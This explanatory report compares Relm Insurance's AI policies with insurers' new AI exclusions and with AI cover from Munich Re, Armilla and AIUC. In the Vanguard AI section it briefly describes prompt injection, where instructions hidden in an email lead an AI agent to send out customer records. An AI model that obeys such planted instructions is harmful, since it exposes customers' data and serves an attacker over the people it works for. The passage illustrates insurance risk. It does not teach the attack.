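# Relm Insurance's AI coverage compared with other AI insurers and with market exclusions

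## Which AI losses are mainstream insurers excluding, and why?

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, either to the company that builds or uses the system or to people outside it. Relm Insurance, a specialty insurer in Bermuda, launched three such policies, NOVAAI, PONTAAI and RESCAAI, in January 2025. Most companies have no AI insurance and rely on their existing business policies, so the case for buying it depends on what those policies pay when an AI system contributes to a loss. That coverage has been changing since late 2025, because many insurers have sought the right to exclude AI losses.

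A company of any size usually holds several policies, each for a different kind of claim. General liability, the standard policy, covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, slander and some copyright disputes over advertisements. Errors and omissions insurance covers claims that a professional or technology service was faulty, including a client's purely financial losses from bad advice or broken software. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches. Directors and officers insurance protects the people who run the company when shareholders or regulators pursue them over how they ran it. Many employers also buy employment practices insurance, which covers claims of discrimination and wrongful dismissal.

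Insurers wrote most of these wordings before generative AI was in common use, and the wordings neither grant nor exclude cover for it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". The term is modelled on "silent cyber". About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses they had not priced, so they added exclusions and later sold cyber cover separately. When a policy is silent on AI, who pays depends on the legal nature of the claim and hardly at all on the technology. For example, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, an employee who pastes confidential data into a chatbot may create a cyber or professional liability claim, while AI-written marketing copy that infringes someone's rights may fall under general liability or media cover.

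### The Verisk forms and the Berkley form

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on. For January 2026, it released three optional endorsements, which are add-ons that change a policy's standard wording. PropertyCasualty360 printed their text. The US insurer W. R. Berkley had already written its own exclusion, titled "absolute", in 2025. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces it in full.

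| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability (harm from goods after sale, or from work after completion) | Bodily injury and property damage |
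| Berkley "absolute" | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Any claim connected with the use, deployment or development of AI |

CG 40 47 removes a business's cover both when its chatbot libels somebody and when a generative system contributes to a physical accident, while CG 40 48 removes it only in the first case.

The three ISO forms all define generative AI as a machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk adapted the definition from those used by government bodies and the association of state insurance commissioners, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the trade association of independent insurance agents. A system meets the definition if it can create content or responses, even if it was doing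 something else when the loss occurred. The forms also exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase broad enough that the law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, suggests policyholders try to negotiate it away.

The ISO forms affect only the injuries that general liability covers. A client who loses money on a wrong AI answer, or an investor who feels misled about a company's AI, would normally look to errors and omissions or directors and officers insurance, which Berkley's exclusion changes. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, by anyone. Its examples include a chatbot's promise, inadequate staff training on AI, and failure to spot AI content that a third party created. It also excludes claims over the company's own statements about AI, breaches of AI law, and demands that the company investigate its AI risks. The word "alleged"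 widens the exclusion. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved for the insurer to invoke it.

Suppose an employer uses a model that only scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a rejected applicant sues for age discrimination. To exclude the claim under CG 40 47, the insurer would first have to show that the model meets the form's definition of generative AI. The model sorts people and doesn't write anything, and the Big “I” draws a similar distinction between AI that processes data to make decisions and AI that creates new content. The insurer could argue that a score is a "response". That argument looks weak for a conventional statistical model, but considerably stronger if the vendor built the tool on a large language model and instructed it to output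 a number, because the underlying model can still write. The argument may never arise in practice, because a discrimination claim would more likely go to the employment practices policy, and none of the three ISO forms applies to that policy.

Berkley's definition leaves much less room for dispute. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and an applicant's score is ordinarily understood as a prediction or a recommendation. The National Law Review article describes the definition as open to a myriad of interpretations, which may be true for borderline systems, but this tool clearly falls within it. If the applicant also sued the directors, or shareholders later sued them over the tool, a directors and officers policy with this exclusion would not pay. Nor would the tool vendor's errors and omissions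 policy if it carried the same clause. The employer's separate employment practices policy would still apply unless it has a similar clause, and Fenwick reports that such wording is now appearing in those policies too.

### Filed, approved, available or attached

An AI exclusion takes cover away from a customer only when an underwriter attaches it to that customer's policy. Headlines about insurers "dropping" AI tend to conflate this with three other events: an exclusion form becoming available for insurers to use, an insurer filing a form with state regulators, and a regulator approving it.

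Insurers have been able to use the ISO forms since January 2026, and Verisk is preparing more. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* lists generative AI exclusions for small-business package policies and farm policies among its planned filings for 2026. CSIS reports that the company confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own.

AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks by November 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, among others, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, analysed over 40,000 forms from January 1 to April 21, 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement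 and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions. About 40% of those exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once the policy underneath has run out. A company's first layer of insurance could therefore cover an AI claim while the layers above it do not.

State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of requests to drop AI coverage. CSIS traces this widely cited figure to an April 23, 2026 report in The Information, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, which covered requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews found that over 41% of filings in the early months of 2026 had been approved and under 1% disapproved. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible if most of the remaining filings were still pending. Insuraviews' figures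 imply an approval rate above 97% among decided filings.

Regulators rarely reject AI exclusions, but this is limited evidence that they endorse them. In "file and use" states, an insurer may treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't object within a set time. Big “I” reports that regulators who did reject AI exclusions objected to overly broad language, missing or inadequate definitions, terms that removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

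There is much less evidence that insurers are attaching these exclusions to policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. The research organisation RAND looked at regulatory filings for a September 2026 report and had no adoption data either. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) cites RAND's estimate that more than 80% of US property and casualty policies contain ISO wording of some kind, but that estimate does not measure use of the AI forms.

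The strongest claim that these exclusions are already widespread comes from *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), which reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. The headline of a second Rosanes article goes further: *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (CGL is commercial general liability). If a "record" is a form on file with a regulator, the figure is the number of permissions to use the exclusion. If it is an issued policy, the figure represents a very small share of American businesses. Neither reading supports the idea that the typical company has already lost its cover.

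Insurers have reasons to obtain an exclusion form but not use it. Alana McMullin, an insurance litigator at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions may make a policy harder to sell when every customer uses AI, though she still expects rapid adoption of exclusions in most lines. Brokers are also pushing back. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication.

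### Why insurers want the option

AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims from it would probably increase. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, in a February 2026 paper that CSIS quotes, found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". If so, they pay any AI claims out of premiums set for other risks, such as falls and fires, which gives them another reason to exclude AI. Lam argues that without the exclusions, an underwriter who dislikes the AI exposure may refuse to cover the customer at all.

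Insurers mostly lack the data they would need to price AI risk properly. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that their answers rested largely on opinion, because insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI. The size of a typical loss is also hard to estimate. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars over a discount that its chatbot had invented, while the solar company Wolf River Electric is claiming at least $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. Pricing is harder still because one fault in a widely used model could produce claims on many policies at once.

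Insurers also point to rising litigation. Testudo, which sells AI insurance itself, counted a 978% rise in cumulative US generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, though from a very small base. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI suits in the litigation database RAND examined concerned intellectual property or the training of models. Those are claims against AI developers, so they give an insurer little reason to exclude AI losses from the policy of a contractor or retailer that drafts its emails with a chatbot. RAND's incident data fit the exclusions somewhat better, at least for personal and advertising injury, since 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

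### What the existing policies still pay

Policyholders' lawyers reply that most of these losses are old risks involving new technology, and that existing insurance already covers them. According to the law firm Jones Day, an autonomous vehicle accident fits general or product liability insurance, a discriminatory hiring tool fits employment practices or directors and officers cover, and an exaggerated claim about a company's AI fits directors and officers cover. A supply-chain stoppage after a logistics platform fails may fit cyber or property insurance. The firm adds that, under established rules of interpretation, exclusions must be drafted clearly and read narrowly in favour of coverage. Jones Day represents policyholders, so its view is likely to be somewhat optimistic. But Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reach a similar view in their law review essay *Insurance and the Law of Artificial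 Intelligence*. They argue that several existing forms of liability insurance already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, finds instead that even the most relevant cyber and technology liability products leave organisations exposed to significant AI-specific harms. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Abraham and Sharkey are writing about liability to other people under all the policies that might cover it, while Kenneally's evidence concerns two types of product and the harms they don't cover.

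A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, also needs careful reading. It sets 14 AI risks against eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss, so the number of exclusions is weak support for CSIS's use of the table to illustrate insurers' retreat from AI. A similar table for almost any risk would show mostly exclusions, because each line covers only certain kinds of loss. Directors and officers insurance, for example, does not pay for bodily injuries, whether or not AI is involved.

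RAND describes insurers whose policies are silent on AI as the largest group, ahead of those that exclude AI and those that expressly cover it. It identified the excluding insurers from their filings but inferred the silent ones by elimination, so the finding is a reasonable deduction, not a count. Policyholders with silent policies have an arguable claim for AI losses but no assurance of winning it. McMullin said in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would read the new exclusions.

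Some mainstream insurers have chosen to cover AI losses explicitly. On September 17, 2026, Beazley, a specialist in cyber insurance, announced affirmative wording, which expressly states that AI-related losses are insured, for its cyber and technology errors and omissions policies. Beazley says the endorsement addresses risks "already covered within existing cyber cover" (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026), so it clarifies the existing cover. *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) reports that a week later the company added two endorsements that appear to provide new cover, one for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems and one for regulatory penalties. CFC, another specialty insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026 and extended it to the cyber section of its policies for financial institutions in September.

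Insurers are also reportedly shrinking AI cover in cyber policies through sublimits, which cap one kind of loss at a fraction of the policy's full limit. CSIS describes such caps as half of the industry's retreat, but it names no insurer that has imposed one and quotes no policy wording. By contrast, Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risks, said the new wording makes clear that clients are protected in a cyber attack, "AI-driven or otherwise", and Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. Sublimits may well exist, since a policy can affirm cover and still cap it, but the public evidence for them is poor.

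Most of this affirmative wording covers a different risk from the one the ISO forms exclude. A company with CG 40 47 on its general liability policy and Beazley's September 17 endorsement on its cyber policy is covered when a criminal uses AI to break into its systems. If the company's own chatbot defames a customer, the general liability policy no longer pays, and the cyber endorsement was written for attacks, not defamation claims.

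## What do Relm's three AI policies cover?

Relm specialises in young industries that struggle to find insurance. It received its Bermuda licence in December 2019. At the time it belonged to Deltec, a Bahamas financial group that also supplied its underwriting capacity, according to the Government of Bermuda. Relm's first policy, in March 2020, covered a blockchain-focused investment firm. Its markets now include digital assets, AI, biotech and space, according to Relm Insurance's *Relm Becomes First Specialty Insurer for Innovative Industries with 50-State MGA*.

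Relm sells three AI policies because it thinks builders and users of AI face different risks. Claire Davey, then its head of product innovation, said in the launch announcement that "AI risks are not homogenous" (Relm Insurance, 2025). Customers may sue a developer over a faulty product. A company that uses someone else's AI may lose income when the system fails, and people may sue it over decisions it made with the system's help.

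| Policy | Intended buyer | What makes it pay | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVAAI | Companies that develop and sell AI products or services | Mainly a claim or regulatory investigation over the product | Damages, legal costs, and fines where the law allows |
| PONTAAI | Companies that build or use AI and whose liability policies may exclude it | A claim that those policies do not cover | Damages, legal costs, and fines where the law allows |
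| RESCAAI | Companies that rely on another firm's AI | A failure or security breach of that AI | The company's own lost income, recall expenses and investigation costs |

At least one of these policies appears to adapt an older one. Relm launched NOVAWEB3, a cyber and technology policy for blockchain businesses, in April 2024, and extended the NOVA cover to other technology companies later that year. Davey doubted that AI needs "a whole new segment of insurance" and expected insurers to adapt their existing products, in an early 2026 interview published as Intelligent Insurer's *Silent cyber whispers cautionary historic tale to AI risk*.

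Almost everything public about the three policies comes from Relm's marketing. Trade press coverage of the launch, such as *Relm launches new insurance solutions for AI liability* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025), largely restated the press release. Relm's articles do not reproduce the policy wordings, which contain the definitions, conditions and exclusions that determine how a claim is settled. A web search found no specimen wording for PONTAAI and no report of a paid claim under any of the three policies. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no claim has been paid, because insurers rarely publicise individual payments.

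Relm does not appear to have substantially revised the policies. Its company history, *Growing strong with our markets*, lists new space policies and an updated investment manager policy in 2026, but no AI product after January 2025. Smaller changes to the wording might not appear there.

### NOVAAI: claims against AI developers

NOVAAI combines cyber insurance with technology errors and omissions insurance. According to Relm Insurance's *Relm’s NOVAAI Solution*, the policy covers claims over errors or failures in AI products and services that the customer sells, licenses or distributes. It also covers copyright and defamation disputes over AI-generated content, breaches of AI regulations, and allegations that an AI system discriminated. The launch announcement calls the discrimination cover a "carveback", meaning the policy generally excludes discrimination claims but makes an exception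 for some. Relm doesn't say how wide the exception is.

Relm has published less about the cyber half of the policy. The announcement lists "deep-fake" digital crime, and Relm's *Redefining Risk* describes a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which criminals impersonated senior managers on a video call and stole $25 million. This part of NOVAAI would presumably reimburse customers for money stolen from them. Relm's general sales page, *Artificial Intelligence Insurance*, also mentions data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and theft of the model itself, but doesn't specify which policy covers them.

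Relm's main example for NOVAAI is a company that sells recruitment software that reads résumés, filters candidates and conducts interviews. Regulators discover that the software discriminates against certain groups, and the company faces an investigation, civil fines and legal claims. Relm argues that a standard technology errors and omissions policy would not explicitly cover fines or claims over AI regulations, whereas NOVAAI does. NOVAAI would therefore suit the software vendor in the earlier hiring example, whose ordinary policy might contain Berkley's exclusion. The employer that used the software would need other cover.

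NOVAAI pays fines only "where insurable by law". Many jurisdictions restrict insurance for regulatory penalties, so this condition could remove much of the benefit. In another of Relm's scenarios, a heart disease tool works poorly for women because its developer trained it mainly on men's data. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on high-risk systems. If the law prevented Relm from paying such a fine, the developer could still claim its legal costs in the investigation and any damages it owed to healthcare institutions that sued.

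That scenario includes claims from healthcare institutions but none from patients. Relm does not list bodily injury among NOVAAI's risks, and it notes elsewhere that technology errors and omissions policies typically exclude bodily injury. A developer of medical AI may therefore also need PONTAAI.

Copyright cover may be harder to buy than Relm's marketing implies. In one scenario, a games studio uses generative AI to design avatars, and the owners of well-known franchises sue because the avatars resemble their characters. Relm says the damages and defence costs are insurable under NOVAAI. But a year later, Davey told Intelligent Insurer that generative AI companies were struggling to get cover and that Relm was worried about their "quite catastrophic, large exposure".

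Relm's underwriters ask where training data came from, what licences apply to it, and how far humans oversee the system. They also want regular testing after deployment. In Crowdfund Insider's *Insurance in the AI Era*, Davey said the underwriters also look for controls against bias. Relm could refuse to insure a developer that trained its model on unlicensed material, or could exclude the copyright risk. It is unclear whether a customer would lose its cover if it stopped testing after buying the policy.

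### RESCAAI: losses when a supplier's AI fails

RESCAAI is first-party insurance, meaning that it pays the policyholder's own losses. It is for companies that use another firm's AI in their operations or build it into their products. Relm Insurance's *Relm’s RESCAAI Solution* lists four kinds of loss:

- income lost when a failure or breach of the AI interrupts the business
- income lost, and extra expenses incurred, because of bad publicity about the AI
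- the expense of recalling products
- the cost of investigating the failure so that the company can fix it

In Relm's recall example, a manufacturer sells interactive toys that use another company's AI to process voice commands. A bug in a software update makes the toys behave unpredictably, and the manufacturer recalls them because they may put children at risk. RESCAAI would reimburse recall expenses. Relm lists compensating customers and making replacement toys among the manufacturer's costs, but does not confirm that the policy pays for both.

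In a second example, an online shop's AI supplier suffers a security breach during the Black Friday sales. Pages load slowly, product suggestions are wrong, and customers abandon their purchases. RESCAAI would pay the shop for lost income and a forensic investigation.

Something has broken in both examples. It is less clear whether RESCAAI would pay if the supplier deliberately withdrew a model, or replaced it with a new version that worked normally but suited the customer's business less well. Relm's stated trigger is a "failure or breach", so a customer would need to check how the policy defines "failure".

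RESCAAI also appears to exclude AI that the customer built. An online shop that built its own recommendation engine might consider NOVAAI if it also sold the engine to others. The older NOVAWEB3 policy included business interruption, according to Relm Insurance's *Innovative businesses need innovative insurance*, but Relm's summary of NOVAAI doesn't mention it.

If one of the faulty toys injured a child, RESCAAI would not pay the family's claim. That is a third-party claim, so it would go to the manufacturer's liability insurance. PONTAAI is meant for cases where that insurance excludes AI.

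### PONTAAI: liability that other policies leave out

PONTAAI is an excess "difference in conditions" policy, which sits above a company's other liability policies and has broader terms of its own, so it can pay claims that those policies don't cover. An ordinary excess policy pays once the policy beneath it reaches its limit, and usually adopts that policy's terms, so an AI exclusion in the lower policy will often apply to both.

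Suppose a company has $1 million of general liability cover with the CG 40 47 exclusion attached, and a court orders it to pay $600,000 for an injury caused by a generative AI system. The general liability insurer pays nothing. An ordinary excess policy also pays nothing, because the claim is below $1 million and the policy normally follows the same exclusion. A difference in conditions policy that covered AI injuries would pay the $600,000, minus any share the company had agreed to pay itself.

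Insurers have long sold this kind of policy to protect directors and officers. Insurance Journal (2015) reports that the US insurer RLI's version pays when a company cannot or will not cover its directors' losses, or when the underlying insurance is exhausted or does not exist. PONTAAI applies the idea to "artificial intelligence liability" arising from bodily injury, property damage, personal injury, professional negligence, discrimination, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and violation of AI regulations.

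Relm Insurance's *Relm’s PONTAAI Solution* illustrates the policy with a medical misdiagnosis. A private healthcare provider uses a predictive AI tool to help evaluate patients. The tool misdiagnoses a critical condition, treatment is late, and the patient suffers severe complications. The patient sues the provider for negligence and does not sue the company that sold the tool. Relm then considers four policies that might pay:

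1. The provider's medical malpractice policy may exclude claims related to computer system failures, or may be silent about them.
2. The provider's general liability policy will typically exclude injuries that arise from professional healthcare.
3. Product liability insurance typically covers the vendor of the tool, and does not extend to a provider that uses it.
4. Technology errors and omissions insurance is also something the vendor typically buys, and it excludes bodily injury.

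If none of these policies responds, PONTAAI is supposed to pay the provider's damages and legal costs.

The gap is smaller than this list suggests. The third and fourth policies belong to a vendor that the patient did not sue, and general liability insurance is not intended to cover medical treatment, so the outcome depends on the malpractice policy. If that policy does not mention AI, the provider can argue that it covers negligent diagnosis whatever tool the doctor used. PONTAAI would then matter only if the malpractice insurer refused to pay or the policy's limit was used up. If the malpractice policy excludes computer failures or AI, PONTAAI could be the provider's only cover.

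A formal refusal based on an AI exclusion would make the gap in cover obvious. But an insurer whose policy is silent on AI might dispute the claim for months, and Relm has not explained whether PONTAAI would pay in the meantime and recover the money later, or wait for the dispute to end. In Relm Insurance's *Edge of Hot Topics*, Davey criticised silent insurers for "hedging their bets" about whether they will pay.

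The injury cover also depends on what counts as a "failure", because Relm says it applies to harm "caused by AI system failures". A diagnostic tool that detects 95% of cases of a disease will miss the other 5% even when it works as designed. Relm's scenario implies that a missed diagnosis counts as a failure, and the policy would be of limited use to a hospital if missed diagnoses were not covered.

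Relm's other PONTAAI scenario involves purely financial harm. A logistics firm's AI recommends poor routes and stock levels, shipments arrive late, and clients impose penalties. The firm's cyber policy covers only security failures, and its technology policy excludes performance problems with other companies' AI. Relm presents PONTAAI as the solution, but breach of contract is not among its eight causes, and liability policies often exclude penalties that the insured agreed to in a contract. To be covered, the firm would probably have to show that its clients' claims amounted to professional negligence.

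### How well PONTAAI matches the new exclusions

PONTAAI's list of causes covers most of what the Verisk and Berkley exclusions remove, with one major uncertainty.

| Exclusion | Match with Relm's description of PONTAAI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 (general liability) | Good: Relm lists bodily injury, property damage and personal injury |
| CG 40 48 (general liability) | Fairly good: Relm lists personal injury and intellectual property infringement, but does not name advertising injury |
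| CG 35 08 (products and completed operations) | Fairly good: Relm lists bodily injury and property damage, but does not name product liability among the policies beneath |
| Berkley, errors and omissions | Good: Relm lists professional negligence |
| Berkley, directors and officers, and fiduciary | Unclear: Relm names neither type of policy |

Relm describes PONTAAI as sitting above programmes "such as" cyber, technology, professional and general liability insurance. The list doesn't mention directors and officers insurance, but it may be incomplete, so it is unclear whether PONTAAI can sit above that too. The eight causes also fit many claims against directors poorly. If investors sued because the board had exaggerated what the company's AI could do, the closest cause would be violation of AI regulations, and a claim under ordinary securities law might not qualify.

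Relm sells a separate difference in conditions policy for directors and officers. Relm said when announcing it that clients and brokers often ask it to "write back exclusions" that other insurers have imposed, which could in principle restore cover for AI claims. However, this is "Side A" insurance, which mainly protects directors personally when their company cannot pay on their behalf, so the company might still have no cover for its own share of a shareholder lawsuit. Relm announced this policy before its AI policies, and the announcement did not mention AI.

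A gap in coverage could remain even where the categories match. CG 40 47 excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which is broader than injury caused by an AI system's failure. Suppose a shop worker asks a chatbot how to assemble a display stand and gets correct instructions but skips a step, and the stand falls on a customer. The general liability insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's answer, while Relm could argue that no AI system failed. A buyer could reduce this risk by asking Relm to cover any injury that falls under the underlying policy's AI exclusion.

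## How do Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC insure AI differently from Relm?

Relm's NOVAAI and PONTAAI pay mainly when someone brings a claim against the policyholder, and RESCAAI pays when a supplier's AI fails. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), also sells policies with a performance trigger, which pay when a model's measured results miss an agreed threshold. Armilla, based in Toronto, sells liability insurance for AI that doesn't work as intended. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for companies that earn the certificate.

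### Munich Re: cover for missed targets

Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now sells AI insurance under the name aiSure, in three versions:

- The contractual liability version is for AI vendors. The vendor guarantees a level of performance to its customers, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes them if the model falls short.
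- The own damages version is for companies that use AI in their own business, whether they built the model or bought it. It covers their financial losses from the model's errors.
- The general liability version is for both vendors and users. It covers lawsuits over discrimination, copyright infringement and other harms.

Munich Re says its AI policies require "no legal liability element", so a policyholder does not have to show that anyone was negligent. This presumably applies to the contractual and own damages versions, since the general liability version covers lawsuits.

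Suppose a vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, but the model gets 8% of 100,000 decisions wrong, and each error costs the customer €50. The model has made 8,000 errors, 3,000 more than the guarantee allows, so the vendor owes the customer €150,000. Munich Re would reimburse the vendor, minus any share the vendor had agreed to bear. The customer gets nothing for the other 5,000 errors, which cost it €250,000.

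The payout depends heavily on how the contract measures errors. A model with a true error rate of 5% will make eight or more errors in 100 decisions about one time in eight, just by chance. Over 100,000 independent decisions, an observed error rate of 8% could not plausibly be due to chance. The contract also has to define an error, which is fairly easy when a bank later learns which transactions were fraudulent, but harder when a chatbot gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

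Some of Munich Re's examples use other thresholds. A vendor could guarantee that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re would pay for each one it missed. In Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI model, and the policy pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". That trigger would be harder to apply than an error rate, because someone would have to judge what a competent valuer would have decided about the same house.

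Munich Re's *aiSure™* page presents this kind of insurance as suited to frequent, small errors that add up to a large loss. Relm's examples are mostly single serious events, such as a toy recall or a misdiagnosis. Munich Re also needs more technical evidence before it offers cover. It examines how the customer built the model and uses past performance data to estimate how often the model will underperform.

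In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling a policy that draws on aiSure (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). It covers AI developers and vendors for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars when a model misses defined performance standards. Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite the policy, and Munich Re supplies technical expertise and analysis.

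Mixides describes the policy's structure as "parametric-like". A true parametric policy pays a preset sum when a measurement, such as wind speed, crosses a threshold, without an assessment of the actual damage. It is unclear from "parametric-like" whether Mosaic's customers would have to document their losses as well as the error rate. Mosaic expects ordinary cyber and errors-and-omissions policies to keep covering outages, data breaches and negligent deployment. A vendor might therefore want both Mosaic's policy, for missed accuracy targets, and NOVAAI, for claims that its product was faulty.

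Munich Re's US subsidiary HSB sells a more conventional product, AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses, which it introduced in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the same categories that the CG 40 47 exclusion removes from general liability policies. Businesses can buy it only through other insurers, which add it to their own policies once regulators approve.

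HSB's cover appears broader than PONTAAI in one respect. HSB says it applies to injury or damage "due to the insured's use of AI", whereas Relm refers to harm caused by AI system failures. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance retailer's employee follows a chatbot's instructions for installing a dishwasher and causes a leak. HSB's description would also fit the earlier case of the fallen display stand.

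### Armilla: liability for AI that underperforms

Armilla and the specialty insurer Chaucer first worked together on what Insurance Journal calls a "warranty style" product. A warranty backs a vendor's promise that its product will work, so this probably resembled aiSure's contractual version. Customers wanted broader protection, and in April 2025 the two companies launched a liability policy. Armilla sells it as a coverholder, a firm authorised to write policies for Lloyd's underwriters, who carry the risk.

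Armilla's policy applies when an AI system underperforms. Armilla (2025) lists as examples a failure "to perform as intended", critical errors, and hallucinations, which are false outputs that a model presents as fact. Insurance Journal adds model drift, a decline in performance over time. The policy pays legal costs and liabilities to other people, so it would not replace the policyholder's own lost income.

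A successful claim therefore seems to need both an underperforming system and a third party who demands compensation. Underperformance could be difficult to prove if nobody wrote down what the system was intended to do. A vendor with a documented accuracy target would have more evidence to rely on than a company that let a chatbot answer any question. Proving drift would also require records of how well the model worked earlier.

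Armilla's policy is standalone, so its customers should not have to wait for another insurer to refuse a claim, as PONTAAI's customers might. At launch it was available only to US policyholders, but it covered claims worldwide.

In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer combined Armilla's policy with Chaucer's cyber and technology errors and omissions policy in a package called Vanguard AI. According to Chaucer, its policy responds first to data breaches, ransomware, system outages and technology services liability. Armilla's policy covers erroneous outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents if no cyber event has occurred. Each policy has its own limit, so AI claims do not use up the cyber cover.

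Some losses could fall under either policy. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection, and an AI agent that reads the email sends out customer records. That is arguably both a data breach and an action by the agent. Vanguard AI has predefined rules for allocating mixed losses "by harm", but Chaucer's announcement doesn't include them. Agreeing the rules before a loss is still an advantage over PONTAAI, which may sit above policies from insurers that have no such agreement with Relm.

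### AIUC: certification before insurance

AIUC launched in July 2025. Its co-founder Rune Kvist argued that insurance gives companies a financial reason to make agents safer, much as drivers get better rates for cars with airbags, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. A vendor goes through the following steps:

1. The vendor puts in place the controls that AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires.
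2. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC checks those controls.
3. AIUC tests the agent by trying to make it fail, and repeats the tests every three months.
4. AIUC reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.
5. Insurers use the results to decide whether to insure the agent and on what terms.

The July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1 contains 51 active requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reproduces them. Vendors must have outside experts test for harmful outputs, off-topic answers, hallucinations and misuse of tools at least every three months. They must also have certain documents, such as a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money.

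AIUC's certificate indicates that a particular agent met AIUC's criteria when the auditor and AIUC examined it. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not "imply a guarantee of safety". The insurance is a separate promise to pay for specified losses, and its wording could exclude a failure that AIUC had tested for.

Some news reports don't clearly separate certification from insurance. When the coding platform Lovable earned the certificate in August 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) said that customers using a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's against the failures the standard targets. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with such a policy, says only that certification enables insurance, which insurers offer to those who earn the certificate. A retailer choosing a certified agent should therefore ask to see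 the policy as well as the certificate.

ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company with a live AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says that insurance is now possible for risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. Its account doesn't include a failure rate, the insurer's name or the policy's exclusions.

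InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs' policy covers agents deployed by its customers. ElevenLabs also invites those customers to certify their own agents, and says its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer took four weeks to certify an agent that handles property inquiries. It is unclear whether the policy covers an agent that a customer has configured but not certified.

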